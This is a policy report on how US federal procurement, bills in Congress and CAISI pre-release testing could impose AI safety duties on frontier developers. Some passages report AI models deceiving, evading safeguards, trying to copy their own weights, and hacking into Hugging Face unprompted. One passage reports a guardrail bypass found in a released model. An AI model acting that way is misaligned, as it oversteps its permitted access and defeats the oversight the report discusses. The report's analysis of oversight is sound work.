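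| Schoemaker | Suppliers of AI to the government | Risk management and incident reports | Outside auditors for riskier systems; government decides | Cannot win the contract | Procurement rules |
| Center for American Progress | Federal contractors that manage staff with AI | Testing, monitoring and disclosure to workers | Left open | Breach of a binding contract condition | Federal Property and Administrative Services Act |
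| Center for AI Policy | AI models that agencies buy | Tests for five risks | US AI Safety Institute coordinates | No penalty in the published summary | OMB purchasing guidance |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Frontier developers that sell to governments | Audit and AI insurance | Accredited auditors | Government does not buy | Procurement policy, perhaps followed by statute |

### One product or the whole company?

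Schoemaker thought outside audits would be feasible for AI because they could examine a single product. In his account, the government had much more success auditing individual cloud services than trying to audit contractors' security company-wide. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by contrast, argues that nobody can be highly confident about a company's safety after examining one system in isolation, since an employee could switch off a safety feature or carry the model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

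Both can be right, because an audit of one product has a narrower scope than an audit of the whole company. Auditing a company is also harder. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the highest levels of assurance are not yet technically feasible, partly because auditors cannot be sure a company has shown them everything.

ARI's plan falls between the two. It covers companies based on their size, but the evaluation before release applies to individual models. The letter does not specify what happens to a developer's other products if one new model is not approved. If the developer loses all its federal contracts, it has a reason to get every model it releases approved. If it loses only the right to sell that model to agencies, it could release the model to private customers and keep selling agencies an older, approved one.

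### A completed test or a passed one?

Godoy reported that companies would have to pass ARI's review. The letter calls for a completed evaluation and then a greenlight, which would have a similar effect if the government can refuse the greenlight. Both versions go further than OMB's 2024 memo, which called only for documents.

The government could start requiring completed tests almost immediately. Tillipman notes that CAISI had reported more than 40 assessments by May 2026. Requiring a passing grade would also take an agreed standard, and *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that existing rules contain few. They mostly require a company to have some safety policy and largely let the company decide its content. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also hard to grade because better models tend to appear more dangerous. If a high score for hacking skill meant automatic rejection, the government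 would bar itself from buying the most useful tools for cyberdefence. A workable approval process would therefore have to consider safeguards as well as capability, and officials would have to judge how much protection is enough. ARI leaves the benchmarks to NIST and CAISI.

### An executive order or a statute?

An executive order is quicker than a statute and its details are easier to update, but the Center for AI Policy's experience shows the weakness of relying on executive guidance. ARI called the expected order a necessary first step but urged the president to work with Congress on a statute, because the next administration could easily reverse an order. Members of Congress have tried to write some AI conditions into procurement law.

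The Center for American Progress made the fullest case for acting without Congress. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act lets the president set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency, and presidents have used it to impose conditions such as checks on workers' immigration status. But courts blocked two of President Biden's policies that relied on the act, a vaccine mandate for contractors' employees and, in three states, a higher minimum wage. The Center argued that rules on AI tools are different because they would govern the contractor rather than its employees' conduct, and would cost much less than an immediate pay rise. This argument is more persuasive for tools that a contractor uses on federal work than for a frontier model that the government never buys, because the model's link to efficient purchasing is weaker.

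### Objections to using contracts at all

*Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that procurement conditions cannot fully address the risks, because some frontier developers do not sell to governments. It defends the conditions as a middle ground between inaction and an industry-wide mandate, and as a way to create early demand for auditors. Tillipman is more critical in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), calling regulation by contract flexible but "profoundly inadequate".

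Burdensome contract terms may also deter companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause*, warned that GSA's draft could discourage investment in AI for the federal market. Its objection was to government ownership of data, which none of these safety proposals requires. Safety testing could raise the same concern if it delayed releases or exposed trade secrets, though ARI's public catalogue would exclude trade secrets.

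Civil-liberties groups have argued that a well-intentioned contract term can make AI less safe. GSA's March draft restricted vendors' staff from looking at government data. In joint comments, EFF (2026) and its partners accepted the need for privacy but warned that such broad limits could stop a vendor from running routine safety checks or noticing that a system had begun to malfunction. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT, one of those partners, wanted contracts to contain "commonsense guardrails" instead, according to MeriTalk. The limits would also weaken any duty to report incidents, because a vendor cannot report a failure that the contract prevents its staff from seeing.

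## What have bills in Congress tried to write into procurement law?

Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced bills that would require AI vendors to accept testing, report incidents or disclose how they protect their models. But Congress has not made testing before release or a published safety framework a condition of winning federal AI contracts. The AI measures that became law mostly direct the Defense Department to write its own standards.

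### The Federal AI Risk Management Act

One approach is to make agencies follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide that Schoemaker wanted to make compulsory for suppliers. NIST published it in 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** give people responsibility for AI risks and set policies for handling them.
- **Map:** work out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
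- **Measure:** test the system for those risks and keep track of them.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first and act on them, if necessary by shutting the system down.

The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so a developer could work through all four functions, find that its model helps people attack computer networks, and release it anyway. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists weapons-related information among 12 risks, but it also leaves that decision to the organisation.

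Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced the first version of the bill in November 2023, and Representatives Ted Lieu, Zach Nunn and Don Beyer introduced a House version two months later. The bill would have required OMB to tell agencies to build the framework into how they handle AI. It would have affected vendors indirectly, by requiring the officials who write purchasing rules to make sure that agencies bought systems consistent with the framework. Neither version passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

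Lieu, Nunn and Beyer tried again in May 2026 with H.R. 8819. Its official title, as given in Legilist's *HR 8819* (2026), is about requiring federal agencies to use the framework and doesn't mention vendors. The 2023 bill had a similar title and still covered purchasing, so the new bill could still bind vendors. But Legilist shows a referral only to the Science Committee, not to the House Oversight Committee, which is responsible for federal procurement. This suggests that the bill might not bind vendors. Legilist lists no later action. If the bill binds only agencies, it would affect vendors mainly when an agency asked them for documents to complete its own risk assessment.

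### The PREPARED for AI Act

The *PREPARED for AI Act*, introduced in June 2024 by Senators Gary Peters (Democrat) and Thom Tillis (Republican), would have placed more direct demands on vendors. A Senate committee later replaced the whole text, so the terms below are from the original bill.

Agencies would have classified their uses of AI by risk, with the strictest rules for "high risk" uses that could harm people's rights or safety. Before buying, an agency would have evaluated the risks, assessed the likely impact and consulted a team of technologists, security staff, lawyers and civil rights officers. The council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) would have had a year to add these steps to it.

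From the same date, an agency could not have bought AI for a high-risk use until it had put certain terms into the contract. The vendor would have had to:

- limit the system to the operating conditions it was designed for
- accept testing throughout the contract
- report any "adverse incident", explain the cause and hand over the related data
- supply documentation when the agency asked for it
- keep government data separate from other data

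The bill defined an adverse incident broadly, to include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, the failure of an agency's mission, and the denial of a benefit or job to someone who would otherwise have qualified.

The agency could have suspended the system if its risks became unacceptable, or if the vendor was not complying with the latest version of NIST's framework 180 days after its publication. This would have made a voluntary guide partly enforceable against vendors, although a contracting officer would have struggled to prove that a company had violated a framework with no pass-fail criteria.

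Peters and Tillis also addressed some of the gaps that a condition in the FAR alone would leave. Their rules applied to other transaction agreements and even to free software that an agency downloaded. But the contract terms depended on what the agency did with a model, so, as under OMB's current guidance, the strictest rules would probably not have applied to a dangerous model in routine office use.

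The committee sent its rewritten version to the full Senate on December 16, 2024. That Congress ended 18 days later without passing it.

### Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act

A year later, Congress did pass a measure on assessing AI models. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to finish an assessment framework by June 2027. A team led by the department's chief digital and AI officer writes the framework, which must cover testing, security and the documents that describe how a model was developed. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models that the department may buy. The section puts no direct duty on vendors, though they will presumably have to supply much of the information.

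Congress did not specify how well a model must perform. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, since standards in a statute can go out of date and are hard to change. They are more critical of undefined terms such as "governance structures", which, together with the long deadlines, could make it difficult for Congress to judge the team's progress. The team must, however, brief the defence committees within 30 days of major milestones.

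The January 2028 deadline for the first assessments covers only "major" AI systems, defined as those that at least 500 people in the department use each year, excluding systems used solely for research or testing. That covers a chatbot for the whole workforce but not a tool that helps a few dozen specialists plan cyberattacks, even though a failure of that tool could do far more damage. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the excluded systems may include some of the most powerful and hardest to monitor, and it's unclear how far the framework applies to them. The number of users is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is, although a cut-off does keep the first round of assessments manageable. Under the same section, the team must set assessment levels by the risk of each use, and risk would have been a better basis for the cut-off too.

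### Incident reports from the Pentagon's AI suppliers

In 2026, some members of Congress shifted their focus to AI developers. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would cover any company that provides a frontier model to the Defense Department, regardless of the contract's value, and would let the defence secretary decide which models count as frontier models.

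Companies would have to report the theft of model weights, foreign attempts to infiltrate the company, tampering with training data and previously undisclosed "materially concerning" behaviour by a model. That last category includes deception, evading safeguards, new skill at cyberattacks and automated research towards more powerful AI. Companies would also have to report a model's attempt to copy its weights out of the company. PolicyRisk's *S4656*, a bill summary, gives deadlines of 72 hours for some incidents and seven days for others. The duty would apply to existing and new contracts.

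The department itself would have to test an AI system under realistic conditions and get written approval from an official at under secretary level or higher before using it in nuclear command, lethal targeting or certain other high-consequence work. It would also normally have to notify Congress 15 days before the first use. PolicyRisk lists no cosponsors for the bill.

In October, Gillibrand and Republican Senator Jim Banks proposed a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions.

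These companies would have to describe their security practices and disclose who has access to their model weights and training. They would also report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took actions that nobody had prompted. At least every 90 days, they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete. The bill sets two deadlines for new problems:

- **72 hours** after discovery for national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights
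- **seven days** for vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, counted from when the company discovers that the problem is material

The second deadline allows delay, because the company decides when a problem has become material. Even so, these terms would be much stronger than those in GSA's clause. They concern the developer's security in general, so the government would learn of a theft or a misbehaving model even if the department's own systems were unaffected. But the bill's security guidance would be voluntary, and Vincent describes no requirement to test a model before release or to meet a safety standard.

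The number of developers the bill would cover depends on how the department counts the $100 million. If it counts contract ceilings, the four developers that signed agreements in 2025 would all be over the threshold. If it counts actual spending, OpenAI's contract would be far below it. Some developers might have no qualifying deal. The department signed new agreements with eight technology companies in May 2026 but left out Anthropic, with which it was still in dispute.

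Vincent describes the bill as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power before Congress passes wider rules for the industry. Other bills, such as the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, propose such wider rules. Banks also seems to have wanted the reporting duty in the annual defence bill. He described bipartisan work on that bill to make AI contractors report potential insider threats in Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*.

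Representative Ronny Jackson offered a weaker version in the House in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the department publish advice for AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting espionage. It states that contractors need not adopt any of the advice, and it does not require them to report anything.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

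A subcommittee's text from May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, takes a different approach to incident reporting. It would create a department-wide programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, covering near misses as well as systems that cause unintended harm or operate outside approved limits. In the most serious cases, the department would have to write a plan for fixing the problem and confirm that the fixes were in place before continuing to use the system.

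The defence secretary would have to require "prompt reporting", but the text does not explicitly require vendors to report. Instead, it gives contractors and subcontractors a protected channel for reporting. The department could not take action against a company's contract solely because the company had reported a problem in good faith.

This protection may bring in reports from companies that would otherwise keep quiet for fear of losing business. It does little about companies that simply prefer to say nothing, a problem the Banks and Gillibrand deadlines address. The programme covers AI within the Defense Department, so a theft of weights from a developer's own data centre might fall outside it. A law could combine a duty to report with protection for companies that do.

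The same text would speed up purchasing. It directs the department to create a process for adding AI systems to its internal platforms, with a target of 30 days from their public release. The process must include adversarial testing and supply chain checks and follow existing testing rules. But these tests would begin after the model's release, and officials would be under pressure to finish them within a month.

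Another House provision, section 803, could make it harder to add safety conditions of any kind. It limits the use of certain contract clauses in purchases of commercial products, according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Most frontier models are commercial products, so the effect would depend on whether Congress exempted a new safety clause from the limit.

MeriTalk reported that the Senate committee's version would set up a department-wide system for using AI agents. PolicyRisk's *S4784* also lists a forecast of the department's demand for AI, with regular briefings to Congress from September 2027. These provisions cover planning and adoption, and would not require vendors to do safety work.

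The bill was still pending in early December 2026. The House committee approved its version in June, including the incident programme, according to MeriTalk. The full House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). In the Senate, Democrats blocked debate on July 14 over the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The vote to proceed was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. The latest action listed in LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) is another motion to take up the bill, on July 27. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise text from the two chambers, so any of these provisions could still change or be dropped.

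### Which duties survive, and why the defence bill carries them

The table shows how far each measure had progressed by early December 2026.

| Measure | What the vendor would do | What the agency would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8819 | No duty in the official title | Use NIST's framework | Referred to a House committee |
| PREPARED for AI Act, as introduced | Accept testing, incident reports and possible suspension for high-risk uses | Classify and assess uses before buying | Rewritten in committee; expired in January 2025 |
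| Section 1533 | No direct duty | Write an assessment framework and apply it to major systems | Law since December 2025 |
| Gillibrand's June 2026 bill | Report incidents within 72 hours or seven days | Test and approve high-consequence uses | Introduced |
| Banks and Gillibrand's October 2026 bill | Disclose security practices; report incidents within 72 hours or seven days | Write reporting rules and voluntary guidance | Introduced |
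| House defence bill for 2027 | No clear duty; protection for those who report | Run an incident programme; deploy new models faster | Passed the House |

Proposed duties on agencies have advanced further in Congress than proposed duties on vendors. The AI provisions in the final defence act for 2026, for example, largely create groups to develop frameworks, standards and strategies, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* Such provisions are probably easier to pass because they cost companies nothing at first and postpone the hardest question, which is what a vendor must do to be safe enough.

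Congress has been readier to bind companies when the stated threat is a foreign adversary. Section 1513 of the same act orders the department to develop security requirements for AI contractors, and section 1532 bars it from using AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Gillibrand's June bill on accountable military AI had no cosponsors, but a Republican who has warned about Chinese nationals in American AI labs joined her on a bill named after insider threats. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that protecting model weights has better prospects in Congress than testing for dangerous capabilities.

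Supporters of all these ideas tend to turn to the defence bill because Congress nearly always passes it. The 2026 act was the 65th in a row (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). A bill on AI alone is much less likely to pass. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of AI bills updated in August, shows only one that had become law, on removing intimate images from websites. Even a bipartisan proposal from Representative Pat Fallon and Senator Elizabeth Warren, on how the Defense Department buys cloud services and AI models, had not advanced since it was introduced. By contrast, Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 defence act.

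The defence bill is also a suitable place for purchasing conditions because it already sets policy for the government's main buyer of AI. A provision limited to that department would not affect GSA's civilian sales, but Congress can also use the bill to set rules for other agencies. Basumallik and colleagues cite the 2019 act, which effectively stopped the whole government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

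## How would mandatory CAISI testing before release work?

To turn CAISI's voluntary testing into a condition of federal sales, the government would have to specify which models a developer must submit, how long CAISI may take to test them, and what happens if the results are bad.

### The voluntary agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements were continuing on updated terms, according to a government spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

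By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements also cover testing after release and joint research. CAISI focuses on national security, and its budget plans mention cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities.

Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards. If a model only refuses a tester's requests, the tester learns little about what it could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Testing the protected version as well shows how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

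In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support evaluations on USAi, GSA's AI platform for agencies. The agreement gives CAISI a direct link to federal buyers, which mandatory testing would need. The administration has since renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the proposals use the older name.

### The June 2026 order

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for government access to the strongest models. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is above the benchmark threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting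 role in designing the process.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

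The order's disclaimer of licensing covers developing and releasing models, but not what agencies may ask for when they buy AI. Tillipman expects the compulsion to come from those purchasing requirements. An agency could require bidders to take part in the framework without stopping anyone from releasing a model. The law firm Hogan Lovells warned in *Executive Order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security"* that companies that decline to take part may be at an informal disadvantage when competing for government AI contracts.

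A contract condition that copied the order would be narrow, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The designation also gives a buyer little information about whether a model is safe enough to use. Tillipman calls it a risk label, not a seal of approval, so it would make little sense for an agency to refuse all covered models or to buy only covered models. It would make more sense to require that the developer had submitted the model for assessment.

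### What became of the framework

Officials finished the framework on time, but the White House did not publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed it with officials on August 4.

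In a September letter, ARI (2026) and 27 other groups, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked the president to release the rules. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantaged smaller and open-source developers.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

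On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, citing national security, commercial confidentiality and other grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of them. One is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest message is from June 25, which suggests the government was running some version of the process before it finished the rules.

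In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI had still not resumed publishing them in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

A voluntary programme can operate this way because only the participants need to know the rules. A contract condition would need at least some public rules, because every bidder has to know what to do and the contracting officer has to be able to check that they did it.

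### What the condition would have to specify

**When a test is due.** A newly trained model would clearly need a test. Updates are harder to judge, because developers make many and most change little. CAISI could run a short set of tests on each significant update and do a full evaluation only if those tests showed that dangerous capabilities had clearly increased or safeguards had weakened. New tools should also trigger a short test, since a model that can run code and browse the internet may be able to carry out an attack it could previously only describe. The developer would have to give notice before the change, whereas GSA's clause allows notice up to a week afterward.

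The developer would need to give CAISI a nearly final version of the model, with and without safeguards, and the tools customers will be able to use with it. The developer should also share its own test results, so that CAISI does not spend its limited time repeating those tests. In return, the government would have to protect what it receives. The June order lists confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property as matters for the framework to cover.

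The 30 days in the order are an obvious starting point for the length of CAISI's testing period. The period should begin only when CAISI has working access, since otherwise a developer could use up the time by providing access late. At the end, CAISI would give the contracting officer a statement naming the version it tested, the tools attached to it and the dates of testing.

If a developer released a model before CAISI tested it, a strict rule would permanently bar agencies from buying that model, even if it turned out to be safe. But if late tests counted in full, developers would have little reason to wait for testing before release. One compromise would be to accept a late test but bar agencies from buying the model for a fixed period afterwards.

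### Taking part or passing

The condition must also specify whether a developer has to pass the test or only take it. There is a useful option between the two.

| Version | What the developer must do | Who acts on the results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take part | Give CAISI access for the full test period | No one is required to | The developer can sell a model with alarming results |
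| Take part and respond | Also fix serious problems or justify leaving them | The agency that is buying | Many agencies lack the expertise to judge the response |
| Pass | Show that the remaining risk is below a set limit | CAISI or another federal office | No agreed limit exists, and the office can block a sale |

Sexton (2026) makes the strictest proposal in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Developers can leave a voluntary scheme at any time, so Sexton wants mandatory vetting of all frontier models and a ban on releasing any that fail. A contract condition would be much weaker, since a developer could still release a failed model to private customers.

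The middle version seems the most practical for now, because CAISI could start without an agreed pass mark and a developer could not ignore a bad result. But CAISI would have to give the buying agency a summary of its findings, which the current agreements may not allow for every model. An agency that could not judge the developer's response could ask CAISI for advice.

### A new model every two months

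Suppose a developer releases a new model every 60 days and CAISI has 30 days to test each one. Day 0 is the release of the previous model.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 | The developer notifies CAISI and sends its own test results |
| 25 | CAISI gets access to a nearly final version, with and without safeguards |
| 25–45 | CAISI tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks |
| 45 | CAISI reports its findings to the developer |
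| 45–55 | The developer fixes problems and CAISI checks the fixes |
| 55 | CAISI issues its statement for contracting officers |
| 60 | The developer releases the model |

This schedule is tight but possible if the developer has a nearly final model by day 25. If training finishes on day 40, the developer has to either delay the release by about two weeks or give CAISI an unfinished version. A serious problem that took a month to fix would also delay the release, which is the purpose of the test.

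The schedule is harder for CAISI, which must test models from several developers at once. If all five companies with agreements kept to it, they would submit 30 new models a year. Since the first agreements in August 2024, CAISI has completed about two evaluations a month, or 24 a year. At that rate, six models would be waiting after a year, and the next one submitted would wait three months for its test to begin, by which time its developer would have released a successor.

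Testing updates would make the queue longer. If each model had two significant updates, and testing each update took a quarter as much work as a full test, the total would equal 45 full tests a year, nearly double the past rate. These figures are rough, since the 40 evaluations probably varied widely in depth and a mandatory test might take more work than a voluntary one.

CAISI's budget is small for this job. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Gates and Szakal (2026) put CAISI's funding at $11 million in *NIST Budget Update*, and IFP, a think tank, puts it at $15 million. Even the highest figure would pay for only 50 people at an assumed cost of $300,000 each, with nothing left for computing. If all five developers submitted models in the same week, CAISI could assign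 at most ten people to each, leaving nobody to write standards or help GSA.

Dividing the whole budget by 24 evaluations gives a cost of roughly $460,000 to $625,000 each. At that cost, 45 tests a year would take $21 million to $28 million. The administration requested $28 million for fiscal 2027, which might just cover the tests. But the administration also wants CAISI to use that money to study Chinese models and track AI progress.

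Outside groups want much more funding for CAISI. IFP estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year for its readiness tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, and Sexton asks for at least $100 million. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes an expanded centre that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. All three figures cover more than testing before release, so a contract condition alone might cost less.

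In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

### Delays and missed deadlines

A short queue would do agencies little harm, because they could keep using the previous model. With a three-month queue and a new model every two months, they would always be behind private customers. This would be most serious in cyberdefence, where attackers might already have the newer model. The House defence bill sets a target of adding new AI systems to the Pentagon's platforms within 30 days of release, which would be impossible for any model still in the queue.

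A deadline limits the delay, but CAISI may miss it. If the model then becomes eligible automatically, untested models will reach agencies whenever CAISI is short of staff, and developers may gain by submitting several models at once. If the model stays ineligible, a developer that has met every requirement loses sales because CAISI was late. Officials could also delay tests for companies they dislike.

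Provisional eligibility is probably the fairest way to handle a test that CAISI has not finished. A developer that gave CAISI full access on time could sell the model to agencies for low-risk work, such as drafting documents. Agencies would have to wait for the results before using it on sensitive networks. This would not protect the public from a dangerous model that the developer had already released, but a contract condition can do little about that anyway.

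### A secret standard and a buyer who is also the judge

A developer that loses a contract can normally challenge the terms of the solicitation or the way the agency scored its offer. According to Tillipman, such a challenge would not necessarily cover a classified benchmark used in the decision. The June order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" and creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. A company could therefore lose federal business because of a threshold it had never seen.

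CAISI has a good reason to keep some details secret. If it published its test questions and scoring rules, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers could learn from the threat scenarios. Tillipman accepts this but argues that it justifies hiding only the test material, not the standard or the reasons for a decision.

The government is also a customer, so it may want a model quickly, or want to punish a developer that restricts how agencies use it. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which is the main federal buyer of AI and the department that fell out with Anthropic. Officials could abuse a pass requirement more easily than a participation requirement, because they could fail a company that had cooperated fully.

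CAISI is not well insulated from such pressure. One director lasted days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. ABC News reported that critics feared officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

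### Tillipman's alternative

Tillipman proposes that CAISI keep responsibility for the standard while the testing is spread among other organisations. CAISI would publish a common method, and accredited outside testers would apply it in secure facilities. The NSA would contribute details of threats through a classified annex but would no longer control the designation. Developers, competitors, Congress and the courts could then understand what a result meant, even if they couldn't see every test question.

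This design could shorten the queue by adding testers, and no single office would have early access to every frontier model. Private companies can already supply some of the testing tools. Scale AI, for example, published a benchmark of chemistry risks in October through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Sexton warns that private testers would find it harder than an agency to get classified information, and could become "rubber stamps" if the developers pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse is meant to solve the second problem. Accrediting testers also takes time and staff, so CAISI would need more money before it could hand over much of the work. Even with outside testers, a company that failed because of something in the classified annex would have trouble challenging the result.

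### Risks that a test can miss

Even a well-funded tester can't try every way of misusing a model in 30 days. In June 2026, another company told officials that it had found a way around the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable 5, and the government responded with export controls. Sexton notes that the officials the company alerted had not taken part in the model's earlier safety evaluations.

Some failures also happen without customer misuse. According to Forlini, OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar cases. Both developers had agreements with CAISI at the time. Testing whether a model can break into a network does not show whether it will do so unasked, and testing shortly before release comes too late to prevent an accident during development.

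CAISI's agreements already allow testing after release, and a mandatory condition should keep that power. If CAISI or anyone else later found a serious problem, the agency could suspend the model, as GSA's clause allows, until the developer fixed the problem and CAISI tested the model again.

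## What would a required safety framework and incident-reporting duty have to say?

CAISI's test would cover one model for a few weeks. A safety framework and a duty to report incidents would cover what a developer does the rest of the time, but only if the contract specifies what each must include.

A clause that only required the developer to publish a framework would be easy to satisfy. A developer could write that it tests for severe risks and applies appropriate safeguards when a model becomes dangerous. Nobody could show that the developer had broken such a framework, because it doesn't specify the risks, the tests or the point at which the developer must act. The clause would also add little to existing law. California already requires the largest developers to publish frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028.

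### What the state laws require

The three laws use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their framework duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, such as risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. The developer can set its thresholds at any level and word them as loosely as it likes.

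The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the description to be "in detail", which gives officials a better reason to reject a vague document. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, adds a yearly outside audit starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's framework section, so a developer with lenient thresholds could still pass.

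The laws also require developers to follow their own frameworks and, when they release a new model, to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Even so, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) called SB 53 "foundational but limited" and questioned whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

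The European Union's code is more specific in places. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, which none of the state laws require. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

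The table shows what a federal contract could add to the state laws.

| Element | What the state laws require | What a contract could add |
|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and other serious crimes, and loss of control, if the harm could be catastrophic | Thresholds for each of these risks |
| Thresholds | A description of the developer's own | Results that an outside expert could check |
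| Tests and timing | Summaries published by the time of release | Full results for the government before release and after major updates |
| Safeguards | A description of how the developer applies them | A named set for each threshold, in place before release |
| Weight security | A description of security practices | A named security standard |
| Internal use | A description, and regular summaries for the state | The same summaries for CAISI |
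| Exceptions | No specific rule | A named official who approves them, with written reasons |
| Outside review | A description; in Illinois, a yearly audit from 2028 | A yearly audit for every covered developer |
| Changes | Publication and a justification within 30 days | Notice before a change that weakens the framework |

### What a federal clause could borrow

A federal clause could adopt SB 53's definitions and ten topics by reference. Officials would not have to write their own definitions of "frontier model" or "catastrophic risk", and developers could submit the framework they already publish. The clause would only need to spell out the additions in the right-hand column, which would account for most of the new compliance cost.

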